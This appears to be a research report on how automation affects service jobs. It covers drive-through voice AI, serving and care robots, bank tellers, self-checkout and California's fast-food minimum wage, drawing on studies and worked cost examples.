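Drive-through customers cannot easily use a kiosk, so chains have turned to AI systems that talk to them. The early results were poor. McDonald's tried an IBM system in more than 100 restaurants, and videos of botched orders spread online. McDonald's ended the two-year trial in 2024. Taco Bell then had doubts about its own system, as PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* reports.

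Both chains have since gone back to voice AI. By July 2026 Taco Bell had it in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states (Revell, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, 2026). McDonald's is testing a new system that it says is accurate more than 90% of the time. It will start installing the system in the United States in 2027, along with software that tracks stock and weighs each bag before it leaves the window (PYMNTS, *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru*, 2026). Checkers & Rally's, a smaller burger chain, took more than 11 million orders through voice AI in 2026.

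Intouch Insight tested voice AI in June and July 2026 with 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. It found that 90.8% of orders were accurate, up from 82.5% at restaurants with voice AI a year earlier. The average across all 13 chains in the main study was 89.3%, so the AI is now about as accurate as ordinary service. Visits took 5 minutes 14 seconds, only one second less than at the same chains in the main study, and nearly three in ten customers had to repeat something. But the restaurants with AI suggested an extra item on 79% of visits, about 20 percentage points more often than the same chains normally did, and this may be worth more to a restaurant than saving a few minutes of work.

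How much work the AI saves depends on how often staff have to step in. It took at least part of the order on 92 of the 120 visits and completed 77 of those (84%) from start to finish. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a much lower figure for the same three chains, 40% of orders without help from an employee. At a drive-through with 60 cars an hour, an 84% completion rate would leave about ten orders for an employee, who could pack bags in between. A 40% rate would leave 36 orders and free up hardly any staff time.

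How often employees step in on AI orders also varies between chains. In Intouch's 2025 tests, they did so on 3% of orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. These figures come from The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*, an article that promotes Bojangles' supplier.

Managers differ on what the freed time is for. At a Burger King near San Francisco, managers told Owen and colleagues that the AI was meant to replace one employee per shift. Taco Bell presents its AI as relief from the hardest job in the restaurant and says that workers quit less often where they have it, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Lower turnover could save real money, since estimates of the cost of replacing a restaurant worker range from about $2,700 to $5,900. But the claim about quitting comes from the company, and restaurants that adopted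 AI early may already have been better run.

### Robots that carry plates

A typical serving robot is a set of shelves on wheels that drives to the table, where guests take their own plates. Prazak (2026), in *Humanoide Roboter*, reports that some Austrian restaurants use such robots to bring food and take away dishes, but judges that they cannot yet fully replace waiters. Chinese companies such as Pudu and Keenon make many serving robots, and restaurants in China were early users. In Japan, the family-restaurant group Skylark had installed about 3,000 by the end of 2022.

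These robots take over walking, which is only part of a waiter's job. They cannot lift a plate onto the table, notice that a child has spilled a drink or explain the menu to someone with an allergy. Skylark has reported that its staff walk less and clear tables faster. These changes make the job easier, but they do not show that the company employs fewer people. Japanese restaurants were also short of workers when they bought the robots.

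A hypothetical robot that rents for $600 a month would cover its rent by saving one hour of work a day at $20 an hour. But that hour may consist of 15 minutes saved for each of four waiters, in which case the manager can cut a job only if three waiters can handle the restaurant's busiest hour with the robot's help.

### California's $20 minimum wage

California's fast-food wage increase is a test of whether higher wages make machines more attractive to restaurants. On April 1, 2024, the state raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour at fast-food chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide. The change covered more than 500,000 workers, while the lower minimum still applied at independent and full-service restaurants.

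Economists disagree about how California's $20 fast-food minimum wage affected jobs. *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) estimated a loss of 18,000 jobs in the first year, and a revised version, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, adds a second year. *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same two official datasets and found almost no loss. Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, found no loss, according to *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Simply Can’t Wait* (Pandit, 2025) used mobile phone locations to estimate how many people were at work.

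| Study | Data and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | Official job counts, against an estimate of employment without the law | Jobs down 1.5% to 3% after one year and about 3.5% after two |
| Dube | The same datasets, against 20 states with a $7.25 minimum | Jobs down 1.4% by the usual method and 0.3% by the preferred one |
| Reich | Payroll data, job postings and phone locations | No fall in jobs, and weekly pay up 11% |
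| Pandit | Phones that stayed over four hours, against full-service restaurants and shops in the same counties | Staff on site down about 8% |
| Owen and colleagues | Interviews, and records from a Burger King owner | Hours worked per restaurant down 21% in a year |

Dube's preferred method compares California with a weighted mix of states whose fast-food employment had followed the same path. The mix is 61% Idaho and 22% Utah, according to *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of the paper. Apart from that past trend, Idaho's economy looks little like California's.

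Dube also found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the rise. This can distort the dataset that counts everyone paid during a certain pay period, because when one worker replaces another in that period, both are counted. If a restaurant has 20 positions and two change hands, the count is 22. If only one changes hands, the count is 21, a 4.5% fall even though the restaurant still has 20 positions. This can explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because Clemens and colleagues find a similar two-year loss in the other dataset, which Dube followed only to the end of 2024.

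Pandit's larger figure may reflect shorter shifts. A worker whose shift is cut from five hours to three and a half drops out of a count of stays longer than four hours, even though the job still exists. Pandit interprets the result mainly as a cut in hours. The Burger King owner's records are consistent with that interpretation, but they come from one business and have no comparison group.

Employment seems most likely to have fallen by between zero and 3.5%. Dube estimates that pay rose by about 7%, so even with 3.5% fewer jobs, workers as a group would earn about 3% more.

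None of the four studies of jobs and staffing recorded whether a restaurant had installed machines. Owen and colleagues did look for them, and saw kiosks, voice AI and automated dishwashers. They later visited more than 100 restaurants and again reported automation, according to an opinion column in CalMatters, *California’s $20 fast food wage yields higher prices, fewer jobs, more automation* (2026). Reason (2025) describes an owner of 180 restaurants who sped up the use of kiosks and AI after the wage rise, and a kiosk maker told Food On Demand that demand was "off the charts". But visits to California restaurants cannot show what the same chains would have installed without the law.

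*Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2022) provides a better test, using wages and prices from almost every McDonald's in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants that faced higher minimum wages did not adopt touch-screen ordering any faster. Most of the minimum wage increases in that period were smaller than California's later one, so the result may not fully apply to it.

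The pattern is similar for newer machines. Taco Bell uses voice AI in 38 states, at least eight of which must have a $7.25 minimum wage for fast food, since 20 states do. California's wage increase meant that Miso's Flippy robot had to save only about eight hours of work a day to cover its cost, down from about ten, yet Miso had fewer robots in use nearly two years later. The law may have led some restaurants to buy kiosks sooner, but large chains seem to choose their technology for the whole country.

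### Restaurant employment

American full-service restaurants employed 210,000 (3.7%) fewer people than before the pandemic, according to trade association figures that Rogelberg reported in February 2026. Fast-food and fast-casual restaurants, which have most of the kiosks and voice systems, employed 79,000 (2%) more. Automation has not stopped fast food from adding jobs, though it may have slowed the growth.

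The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.3 million waiters and waitresses in 2024. It projects strong job growth for restaurant cooks through 2034 and little change for waiters. Takeaway helps to explain the difference. It now makes up 75% of restaurant visits, according to a trade association figure that Intouch Insight cites. Takeaway meals need a cook but no waiter, so waiters can lose work even if their tasks are not automated.

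### Whether diners want a person

Chick-fil-A, an American chicken chain, has decided to keep people taking orders at its drive-throughs. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says hospitality is too important to hand over to technology, according to *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026). The chain had the slowest drive-throughs in Intouch's 2026 study, at just over seven minutes, but 98% of the testers were satisfied. The food may explain their satisfaction, since Chick-fil-A also shared the top score for taste.

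In the same study, satisfaction was 98.6% when service was friendly and 26.8% when it was not. That gap exaggerates the value of a friendly worker, because testers who get the wrong order after a long wait are unlikely to describe anyone as friendly. Satisfaction at the restaurants with voice AI was 94.2%, almost the same as the 93.8% average for the main study. According to Intouch Insight, testers in 2025 rated the AI systems as friendly 83% of the time, compared with 79% for employees. Drive-through customers therefore seem to care little whether the voice is human, provided the order is right.

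Customers want a person when something goes wrong. Alex Susskind, who studies restaurants at Cornell University, told Sataua about phoning a pizzeria to order one pizza with two different halves. The AI assistant insisted on two pizzas and offered no easy way to reach an employee, so he drove there.

Human service inside fast-food restaurants and coffee shops is often less warm than its defenders assume. Testers in a study by Intouch Insight (2026) described the staff as friendly on only 75% of visits, and nobody greeted them on more than a quarter of visits.

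The human premium is probably larger in restaurants with table service, where guests spend an hour or more with the same waiter and attention is part of what they pay for. American diners often tip 15% to 20%, but tips are a poor measure of what service is worth to them because they are expected to tip even when they would have been happy to serve themselves.

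## Bank tellers and shop cashiers

Machines took over the main task of bank tellers and shop cashiers long ago. Cash machines began handing out money in the 1970s, and American supermarkets began letting customers scan their own shopping in the following decades. The United States still has about 339,000 tellers and 3.1 million cashiers. These two jobs therefore provide long-term evidence of how employment changes after a machine arrives, and no such evidence exists yet for robotaxis or drive-through AI.

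### Cash machines and tellers

Cash machines dispense notes and accept deposits, two of the tasks tellers used to do most often. The United States had 60,000 cash machines in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, according to Econlife (2015). Over the same period, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) attributes this to the falling cost of running a branch. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Because branches cost less to run, banks could open more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers' other tasks also became more valuable. Banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, especially small businesses, and sell them financial products.

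The extra branches did not quite make up for the smaller staffs. A city with 100 branches would have gone from 2,000 tellers to 1,859 (143 branches with 13 each), a fall of 7%. It would have needed 154 branches to keep all 2,000 jobs. The number of tellers nationwide grew by 5% between 1985 and 2002, but total US employment grew by more than a quarter, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

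Many states also relaxed their limits on bank branches in the 1980s and 1990s, as the economist Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist (2015). Some of the new branches would probably have opened even without cash machines.

### Phone banking and the fall in teller jobs

The number of tellers later fell sharply. The table's figures for 1970 and 2010 come from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and those for 2025 and 2035 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

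| Year | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 1985 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2010 | about 600,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The sources may count tellers slightly differently, but that can't explain a fall of roughly 40% in 15 years. If the projection is right, the United States will have about as many tellers in 2035 as it had in 1970, before cash machines were common.

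The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to online banking, including apps that let customers deposit a cheque by photographing it. Cash machines had made each branch cheaper to run, but phones gave customers less reason to visit, and banks began to close branches. The bureau expects the remaining branches to need fewer tellers because newer cash machines can issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches.

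The projected 13% fall in teller jobs by 2035 may be too small. It implies a loss of about 1.4% a year, compared with about 3.7% a year since 2010. If the earlier rate continued, about 230,000 tellers would be left in 2035.

People often use the first part of this history as evidence that automation does not destroy jobs. Bessen used it in 2015 to argue against reading Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate as a forecast of job losses. Brookings gave the same account and noted that the country had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007.

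Bessen's claim about cash machines still holds, since teller numbers did not fall as the machines spread. But the later decline in teller jobs makes the story a poor basis for predictions about other jobs, because it shows that employment can stay steady for 25 years after a machine arrives and then fall. Tellers kept their jobs only while banks wanted more branches, and another technology eventually reduced the need for branches. Bessen later found a similar rise and fall in textile and steel jobs.

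### Self-checkout

At a self-checkout, customers scan, bag and pay for their goods themselves. An employee watches several stations, checks the ages of people buying alcohol and helps when something goes wrong. About 38% of American grocery lanes were self-checkouts in 2025, according to PIA West (2026), an insurance agents' association. This figure is rough at best, because the same article's count of cashiers is about a third of the official one.

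The official count of US cashiers fell about 9%, from about 3.4 million in 2014 to 3,106,300 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*. The bureau projects a further loss of 200,600 jobs by 2035, 6% of the total and the largest loss in any occupation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It cites both online shopping and self-checkout as causes. Shops will still need to hire about 521,300 cashiers a year to replace people who leave, so they can cut these jobs without layoffs by leaving some vacancies unfilled.

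Cashier jobs have declined much more slowly than teller jobs, partly because cashiers also handle returns, stock shelves and mop floors. About 19% of cashiers work at petrol stations, where there may be only one employee on a shift. Automating payment there saves nothing if someone still has to look after the shop.

How much a shop saves with self-checkout depends on how many stations one employee can watch. Suppose a cashier takes two minutes per customer and customers take four minutes to check themselves out. A cashier then serves 30 customers an hour and a self-checkout station serves 15. The table uses the median cashier's wage of $15.81 an hour and leaves out the cost of the equipment.

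| Arrangement | Customers per employee per hour | Wages per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed till | 30 | 53 cents |
| One employee for two self-checkouts | 30 | 53 cents |
| One employee for three | 45 | 35 cents |
| One employee for six | 90 | 18 cents |

### Theft and staffing laws

Self-checkout makes it easier to leave without paying for everything, whether by accident or on purpose. A California Assembly committee's analysis of a bill to restrict self-checkout quotes the bill's author as saying that the machines cause 16 times as much loss as cashiers do. That claim is hard to reconcile with how widely shops use the machines. At that ratio, if staffed tills lost only 0.1% of sales, self-checkouts would lose 1.6%. The difference on a $40 basket would be 60 cents, which is more than the cashier costs in the example.

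Much smaller losses can still erase the savings from self-checkout. If it adds losses of 0.5% of sales, or 20 cents on the same basket, a shop with one employee for every six stations still saves 15 cents per customer, but a shop with one for every three loses about 2 cents. Walmart, Target and Dollar General have announced cuts to self-checkout because of theft and customer complaints, according to the Dallas Observer.

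Some local governments now require stores with self-checkouts to have more staff. Since September 2025, a law in Long Beach, California, has required larger grocery and drug stores to have one employee for every three self-checkouts. It also limits self-checkout customers to 15 items. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana adopted nearly identical rules in 2026, according to *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026). The grocery workers' union, the UFCW, has campaigned for such laws.

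In a Long Beach city survey of 13 store managers and company representatives affected by the law, 10 reported responding by closing their self-checkout lanes completely (Donegan, 2026, *Why self-checkout lanes have been closing*). This fits the example, in which a ratio of one to three removes most of the benefit, but retailers also complained about the item limit and a ban on selling locked-up goods at self-checkouts. Labour groups said the law had made shops safer and reduced their members' workload.

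The survey does not show whether the law created jobs. Several shops reported more staff around the checkouts, but also longer queues and fewer open lanes. If they had replaced every self-checkout with enough cashiers, the queues should not have grown.

Rhode Island will become the first state with such a law on January 1, 2027. The law will require one staffed till for every three self-checkouts, except between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. Employees who monitor self-checkouts may not do other work at the same time (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). A shop with six self-checkouts will need two cashiers plus someone to watch the machines. This is stricter than the ratio in Long Beach.

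### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Amazon tried to remove the checkout altogether with a system it called Just Walk Out. At its Amazon Go convenience shops, the first of which opened to the public in 2018, customers took what they wanted and left.

According to Amazon (2024), the system links customers to a means of payment when they enter and gives each a temporary code. Cameras and weight sensors detect when someone takes an item from a shelf or puts it back. Software then works out which customer took which item, keeps a running list and charges the customer after they leave.

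People also did work that shoppers did not see. According to one report, they were involved in 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022, and news stories described workers in India watching shoppers on video. Amazon denied that anyone watched live video to produce receipts, and said its staff labelled recordings to train the software, as is common with AI systems.

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that staff had labelled a large share of early sales in the bigger shops, though 700 in 1,000 sounded high to him. They also checked a small share of sales before the customer got a receipt, mainly where the software was unsure. Amazon would not disclose how many.

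A company can do less labelling as its software improves, but it has to pay people to check receipts for as long as the software can't reliably record some sales. Without knowing how many receipts people checked, nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the cashiers' work the system eliminated.

In April 2024 Amazon announced that it would remove Just Walk Out from its larger American grocery shops (28 Amazon Fresh stores and two Whole Foods stores). It replaced the system with the Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen that lets customers scan and weigh their own goods. Kumar said that people doing a big weekly shop wanted to see what they were spending as they went. Amazon also had to retrain the software when it rearranged a shop.

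The carts were cheaper as well. Kumar told Del Rey that the carts' cost depends on the number of shoppers, while the cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area it has to cover. Suppose the cameras and sensors cost $20 per square foot a year. A stadium shop of 1,000 square feet with 1,000 customers a day would pay about 5 cents per customer. A supermarket of 35,000 square feet with 2,500 customers a day would pay about 77 cents, which is more than the cashier costs in the earlier example.

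In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its remaining Go and Fresh shops. Fortune (2026) put the numbers at 15 Go shops and 57 Fresh shops. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them. The Fresh closures are not evidence against Just Walk Out, because Amazon had already decided to remove it from those shops. The Go closures are more relevant because Amazon had designed those shops around the system, but they could also have failed because of their rent, prices or location.

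Other companies still use Just Walk Out, and the number of their locations with it grew from about 140 in April 2024 to more than 360 in 2026. Many are in stadiums, airports and hospitals, where customers buy a few things and are in a hurry. At the Seattle stadium Lumen Field, the first shop with the system made 85% more sales transactions per game, according to Amazon. A stadium shop may buy the system to serve more people at half-time, whether or not it employs fewer staff.

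### Replacing workers with customers

Just Walk Out replaces the cashier with a machine that identifies the goods and adds up the bill. Self-checkout instead shifts most of the cashier's work to the customer, who uses much the same barcode scanner as the cashier did. Ordering kiosks in restaurants also rely on the customer's labour.

Self-checkout spread so widely without advanced robotics because customers do the scanning and packing for free. A robot would need good vision and a careful grip, which are expensive, to scan a bag of oranges and pack it without crushing the eggs.

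Self-service can also eliminate paid work without reducing the total work. In the example with six self-checkouts, 90 customers spend six hours scanning and the employee spends one hour watching them. With cashiers, the same purchases would have taken three hours of staff time and three hours of customers' time at the till. The combined time rises from six hours to seven, but the shop pays for one hour instead of three. Some customers still prefer self-checkout because the queue is shorter, and the shop may pass on part of its savings in lower prices.

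Banking combines automation with self-service. A cash machine counts out the notes, and the customer only presses a few buttons. When customers deposit a cheque by phone, they photograph it and software does the rest.

The job of lift operator disappeared completely in this way. Automatic controls took over setting the lift's speed and stopping it level with each floor, and passengers pressed the buttons themselves. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and attributed only one disappearance, that of lift operators, mainly to automation. He classed telegraph operators separately because their jobs went when people stopped sending telegrams. The recent loss of teller jobs is closer to the telegraph operators' case, since many customers no longer need the branch where the teller worked.

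## Care workers for older people

Care workers help older people wash, dress, eat, use the toilet and move about. Banks and shops cut their staff largely by passing work to customers, but care providers cannot do the same because their clients need help with tasks they cannot do alone. A machine that replaced the worker would have to handle a frail person safely.

Japan has spent more than a decade trying to develop such machines. In 2025, 30% of its people were 65 or older, according to Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. Officials expect a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. 凤凰网's *日本百岁老人突破10万，长寿社会的另一面* (2026) reports that 65.8% of care providers already lack staff, with a figure of 82.9% for home-visit staff. Japan has also admitted more foreign care workers and encouraged women and older people to do this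 work. Vogt and Koenig note that many care homes combine several of these approaches.

### Sensors, lifts and talking robots

Japan's government began subsidising the development of care robots in 2013 and their purchase in 2015. It defines a robot as any machine that senses something, makes a decision and acts on it, which includes a mat that alerts a care worker when someone leaves the bed. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 857 Japanese nursing homes had each kind of robot in 2017.

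| Machine | What it does | What staff still do | Homes that had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and room sensors | Alert staff when a resident gets up or falls | Go to the room and help | 14.9% |
| Wearable lifting aids | Support the care worker's back | Lift and steady the resident | 4.7% |
| Other lifting aids | Move a resident between bed and wheelchair | Position the resident and operate the machine | 3.3% |
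| Walking, toilet and bathing aids | Support the resident's own movements | Stay close and do the rest of the task | 5.3% |
| Communication robots | Talk, sing or lead exercises | Set up the robot and encourage residents to join in | 2.8% |

Sensors have since become common, but few homes use lifting aids. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), 66.7% of Japanese residential homes used a bed sensor every day in 2026 and only 9.1% used a lifting aid, even though lifting aids attract larger subsidies.

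Checking on residents with sensors is easier to automate than moving them. If one worker checks 20 residents five times a night and each check takes three minutes, the checks take five hours. With sensors, the worker can skip the rooms where residents are asleep, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used sensors said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

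鞠川阳子, a commentator who supports lifting aids, writes that an aid saves about five minutes each time a worker moves someone from bed to wheelchair, and that a home with 50 residents could gain the equivalent of one or two full-time workers. Saving one eight-hour shift would take 96 moves a day, or about two per resident, which is plausible. The five-minute figure is more doubtful, because if lifting aids saved that much time, far more than 9.1% of homes would probably use them every day.

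Worker hostility does not seem to be the main obstacle. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Latent Profiles and Predictors of Transfer-Assistive Robot Acceptance among Korean Care Workers*, surveyed 421 people whose work included moving patients. They classed 53% as highly accepting of lifting robots, 42% as anxious but moderately accepting, and 5% as having low acceptance.

Some developers are building robots for tasks that don't involve touching residents. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]* describes a robot that shakes out a T-shirt and spreads it flat. A representative said the aim was to give robots work that care staff do not have to do themselves. A hospital in Nagoya has tried a humanoid robot that carries dishes on a tray, shown in a photograph in Udinmwen (2026), *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*.

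### Robots and staff numbers

In the 2017 survey, homes with robots were larger and more likely to employ a human resources manager than homes without them, so comparing the two groups could be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes a home's chance of buying a robot but should not otherwise affect its staffing.

Eggleston and colleagues used as their instrument the number of robots that each prefecture, or regional government, planned to subsidise per nursing home, which ranged from none to 1.16. One more planned robot per home raised a home's chance of having a robot by about 43 percentage points. They attributed to robots any extra staff at homes in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots per home, after allowing for the homes' size, their residents' needs and the local labour market.

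| Outcome in homes with robots | Simple comparison, with controls | Estimate using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more (could be chance) | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more (could be chance) | 26% more |
| Care workers on regular contracts | 3% more (could be chance) | 8% fewer (could be chance) |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | 8% more (could be chance) | About twice as many |
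| Managers who called retention a problem | 2 points fewer (could be chance) | 26 points fewer |

All of the growth came from workers on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and receive fewer benefits. Turnover among care workers also appeared to be lower, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

The staffing estimates look too large to take literally. The average home had about 12 care workers on flexible contracts, so doubling that number would add about 12 people, often after the home had bought only sensors. Revenue did not grow noticeably faster in homes with robots, and it is hard to see how a home could pay for a quarter more staff without extra income.

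Shorter hours could explain the puzzle. Suppose a home has 30 regular care workers on 40 hours a week and 12 others on 30 hours, a total of 1,560 hours. If it replaces the 12 with 24 people on 15 hours, it has 29% more care workers but the same total hours. The survey did not record hours, so Eggleston and colleagues cannot tell whether residents received more care.

The instrument also has a weakness. According to a May 2026 draft of the study, also titled *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, municipalities first ask nursing homes how many robots they plan to adopt, and prefectures base their own plans on the answers. A prefecture with many expanding homes could therefore plan more subsidies and also have more staff. Eggleston and colleagues found that labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. They could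 not repeat the test for 2018 because subsidies had spread to so many prefectures that too little variation remained.

The effect of robots on pay remains unsettled. The study's 2021 working paper found that robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses, and interpreted this as a sign of lighter work. The published version drops that estimate and reports only average pay, which was 0.2% higher for care workers and 1.6% higher for nurses in homes with robots. Both differences could be due to chance. An appendix to the May draft still mentions lower nurse wages and suggests fewer night shifts as the cause.

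Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes again in 2020 and 2022, and a Cato Institute brief summarises the results. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020. Doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people. The difference is far smaller than in the 2017 study and easier to believe, but it is only a correlation. Homes with more monitoring or lifting robots also had higher revenue and longer waiting lists, so successful homes may have both bought more robots and hired more people.

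The later surveys also covered quality of care. As homes adopted more robots, fewer employees left, fewer residents had bed sores, and staff used restraints less often, but robots that help residents move about by themselves were associated with more falls.

### A care home that tried three robots

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion after spending seven months in a care home in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, observing its trials of three robots, which lasted about six weeks each. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Jason Danely, Wright describes the robots as part of a government and industry effort to automate a wide range of care tasks.

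Staff gave up on Hug, a lifting robot, within days. They had to wheel it from room to room, and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but residents followed only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements. Paro, a robotic seal, was more popular. One resident became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and another tried to pull off its fur, so staff had to keep watch.

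Ross Clennett (2024) quotes Wright's conclusion that the robots "themselves required care". Workers had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them repeatedly to residents, monitor them and put them away. If a worker spends ten minutes fetching and storing a robot for a half-hour session, and has to attend the session anyway, the session takes 40 minutes of the worker's time instead of 30. Dutch care staff had similar problems with Zora, a small social robot. Huisman and Kort (2019) followed it in 15 locations for *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes* and list its start-up time among the barriers.

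Wright's findings can be partly reconciled with the surveys. If robots create work, a home that buys them may need more staff, which is what Eggleston and colleagues found. Most of the robots in the surveys were sensors, but none of Wright's three was. Homes can also get rid of robots that fail, so a survey of current owners will tend to find the more useful ones. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* covers two homes that had used wearable lifting aids daily for more than two years, so homes do not always abandon lifting aids.

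The sources disagree mainly about the burden on staff. Both sets of surveys suggest that robots made it easier to keep employees, which would be surprising if robots only added work. But managers may be too optimistic. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston's group, 72% of managers agreed that sensors relieved workers' mental stress, but only 42% of workers who had used sensors said so in the government survey. The surveys are better evidence about sensors than one home's experience with other machines, but Wright's account is more informative about lifting and communication robots because it records minute by minute what workers did with them.

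### Turning, washing and dressing people

Helping a woman with dementia from her bed to the toilet takes a care worker a few minutes. The worker explains what will happen, waits for her to agree, supports her as she stands, and adjusts if she grabs the bed rail or her knee gives way. At the same time, the worker watches her face for pain, keeps her talking and checks her skin for sores. If she agrees to stand and then changes her mind halfway, a robot would need to notice and stop without dropping her.

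Errors in care are also far more serious than errors in a kitchen. A care home that moves each of its 50 residents six times a day makes 300 moves daily. If a robot succeeded 99.9% of the time, it would still fail about once every three days, and a single failure could break a resident's hip.

Machines that do this work are still mostly at the research stage. In February 2025, a team at Waseda University in Tokyo showed reporters a 150-kilogram robot called AIREC rolling a man onto his side, a movement that helps workers change nappies and prevent bed sores. The team hoped to have it in care homes around 2030, at a price of at least ¥10 million (about $67,000). Spread over five years, that is ¥2 million a year, which would pay for about 2,070 hours of work at the average care worker's 2017 wage of ¥965 an hour. A robot that could safely replace one full-time worker might nearly cover its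 purchase price in that time, before counting upkeep and supervision. However, the demonstration used a healthy, cooperative adult, and one success is not enough to estimate how often the robot would fail.

In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), Wang and colleagues used a robot arm to pull sleeves onto 17 people in 510 trials. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of the length of the participant's arm, and someone would have to finish pulling up most of the sleeves. The participants held still in a fixed pose, which many nursing-home residents could not do.

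A bed that turns its occupant is a simpler machine because the person stays on a surface that the designers control. In *Changes in Technology Acceptance of Smart Care Beds Among Long-Term Care Workers*, 20 Korean care workers tried one and rated it about 20% easier to use than they had expected, but no more useful. They were also no keener to use it than before.

In interviews for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, nursing assistants in the Chinese province of Sichuan raised another concern, responsibility for accidents. Most had little or no experience of care robots, so they were talking about what might happen.

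### Low pay and fixed fees

Care workers earn so little that a machine has to be cheap to compete with them. In Japan in 2017, their average pay was only 7% above the average minimum wage. The table shows how much work a lifting aid would have to save each day at that pay if it cost ¥1.2 million, lasted five years and needed ¥60,000 of upkeep a year. Subsidies in 2017 typically covered half of a robot's price, up to ¥100,000. The limit rose to ¥300,000 in 2018, and 鞠川阳子 puts current subsidies for practical devices at 50–80%.

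| Subsidy | Yearly cost to the home | Work it must save each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | ¥300,000 | 51 minutes |
| ¥100,000 | ¥280,000 | 48 minutes |
| ¥300,000 | ¥240,000 | 41 minutes |
| 80% of the price | ¥108,000 | 18 minutes |

The early subsidies covered little of the price of expensive machines but could pay for half of a ¥200,000 sensor, which may be one reason sensors spread first. With an 80% subsidy, price alone no longer explains why so few homes use lifting aids, since a busy home should easily save 18 minutes if the machine is faster than a worker.

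A nursing home has few ways to earn back what it spends on equipment. Japan's government sets the same fees for every home that public insurance covers, so a home cannot charge more for having better equipment. Long-stay homes are about 97% full, so they can take few extra residents. Nearly 60% of care providers run a deficit, according to ifeng (凤凰网). Public programmes also set the price for about three-quarters of American nursing-home residents. Baumol's cost disease pushes up homes' labour costs, so they have less to invest each year if the payer holds fees down.

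Fewer injuries could justify a lifting aid even if it saves no time. About 14% of people who left care work in Japan cited back pain as a reason, and more than 85% of the managers in the 2020 survey agreed that lifting aids reduced the physical strain. But a care home gains only part of the benefit of preventing a back injury, because the worker would have borne some of the harm.

### The demand for care workers

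The United States had about 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau projected that the number would grow by 17%, or about 740,000 jobs, by 2034. That increase is more than twice the number of bank tellers in the country. Including vacancies left by people who quit or retire, employers would have to fill about 766,000 of these jobs a year.

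Pay has risen but remains low. The median for these aides was $24,200 a year in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Desperate for workers, aging Japan turns to robots for healthcare* (2019). By 2024 it was about $34,900, an increase of 44%, or roughly 15% after inflation.

Many of these aides work in their clients' homes, where a machine may serve only one person. The lifting aid that costs ¥300,000 a year adds about ¥14 to the cost of each move in a nursing home that uses it 60 times a day. In a private home that uses it four times a day, it adds about ¥205, enough to pay for 13 minutes of a care worker's time. In a 2021 study that Clennett cites, only 2% of 444 Japanese home-care providers had any experience with a care robot.

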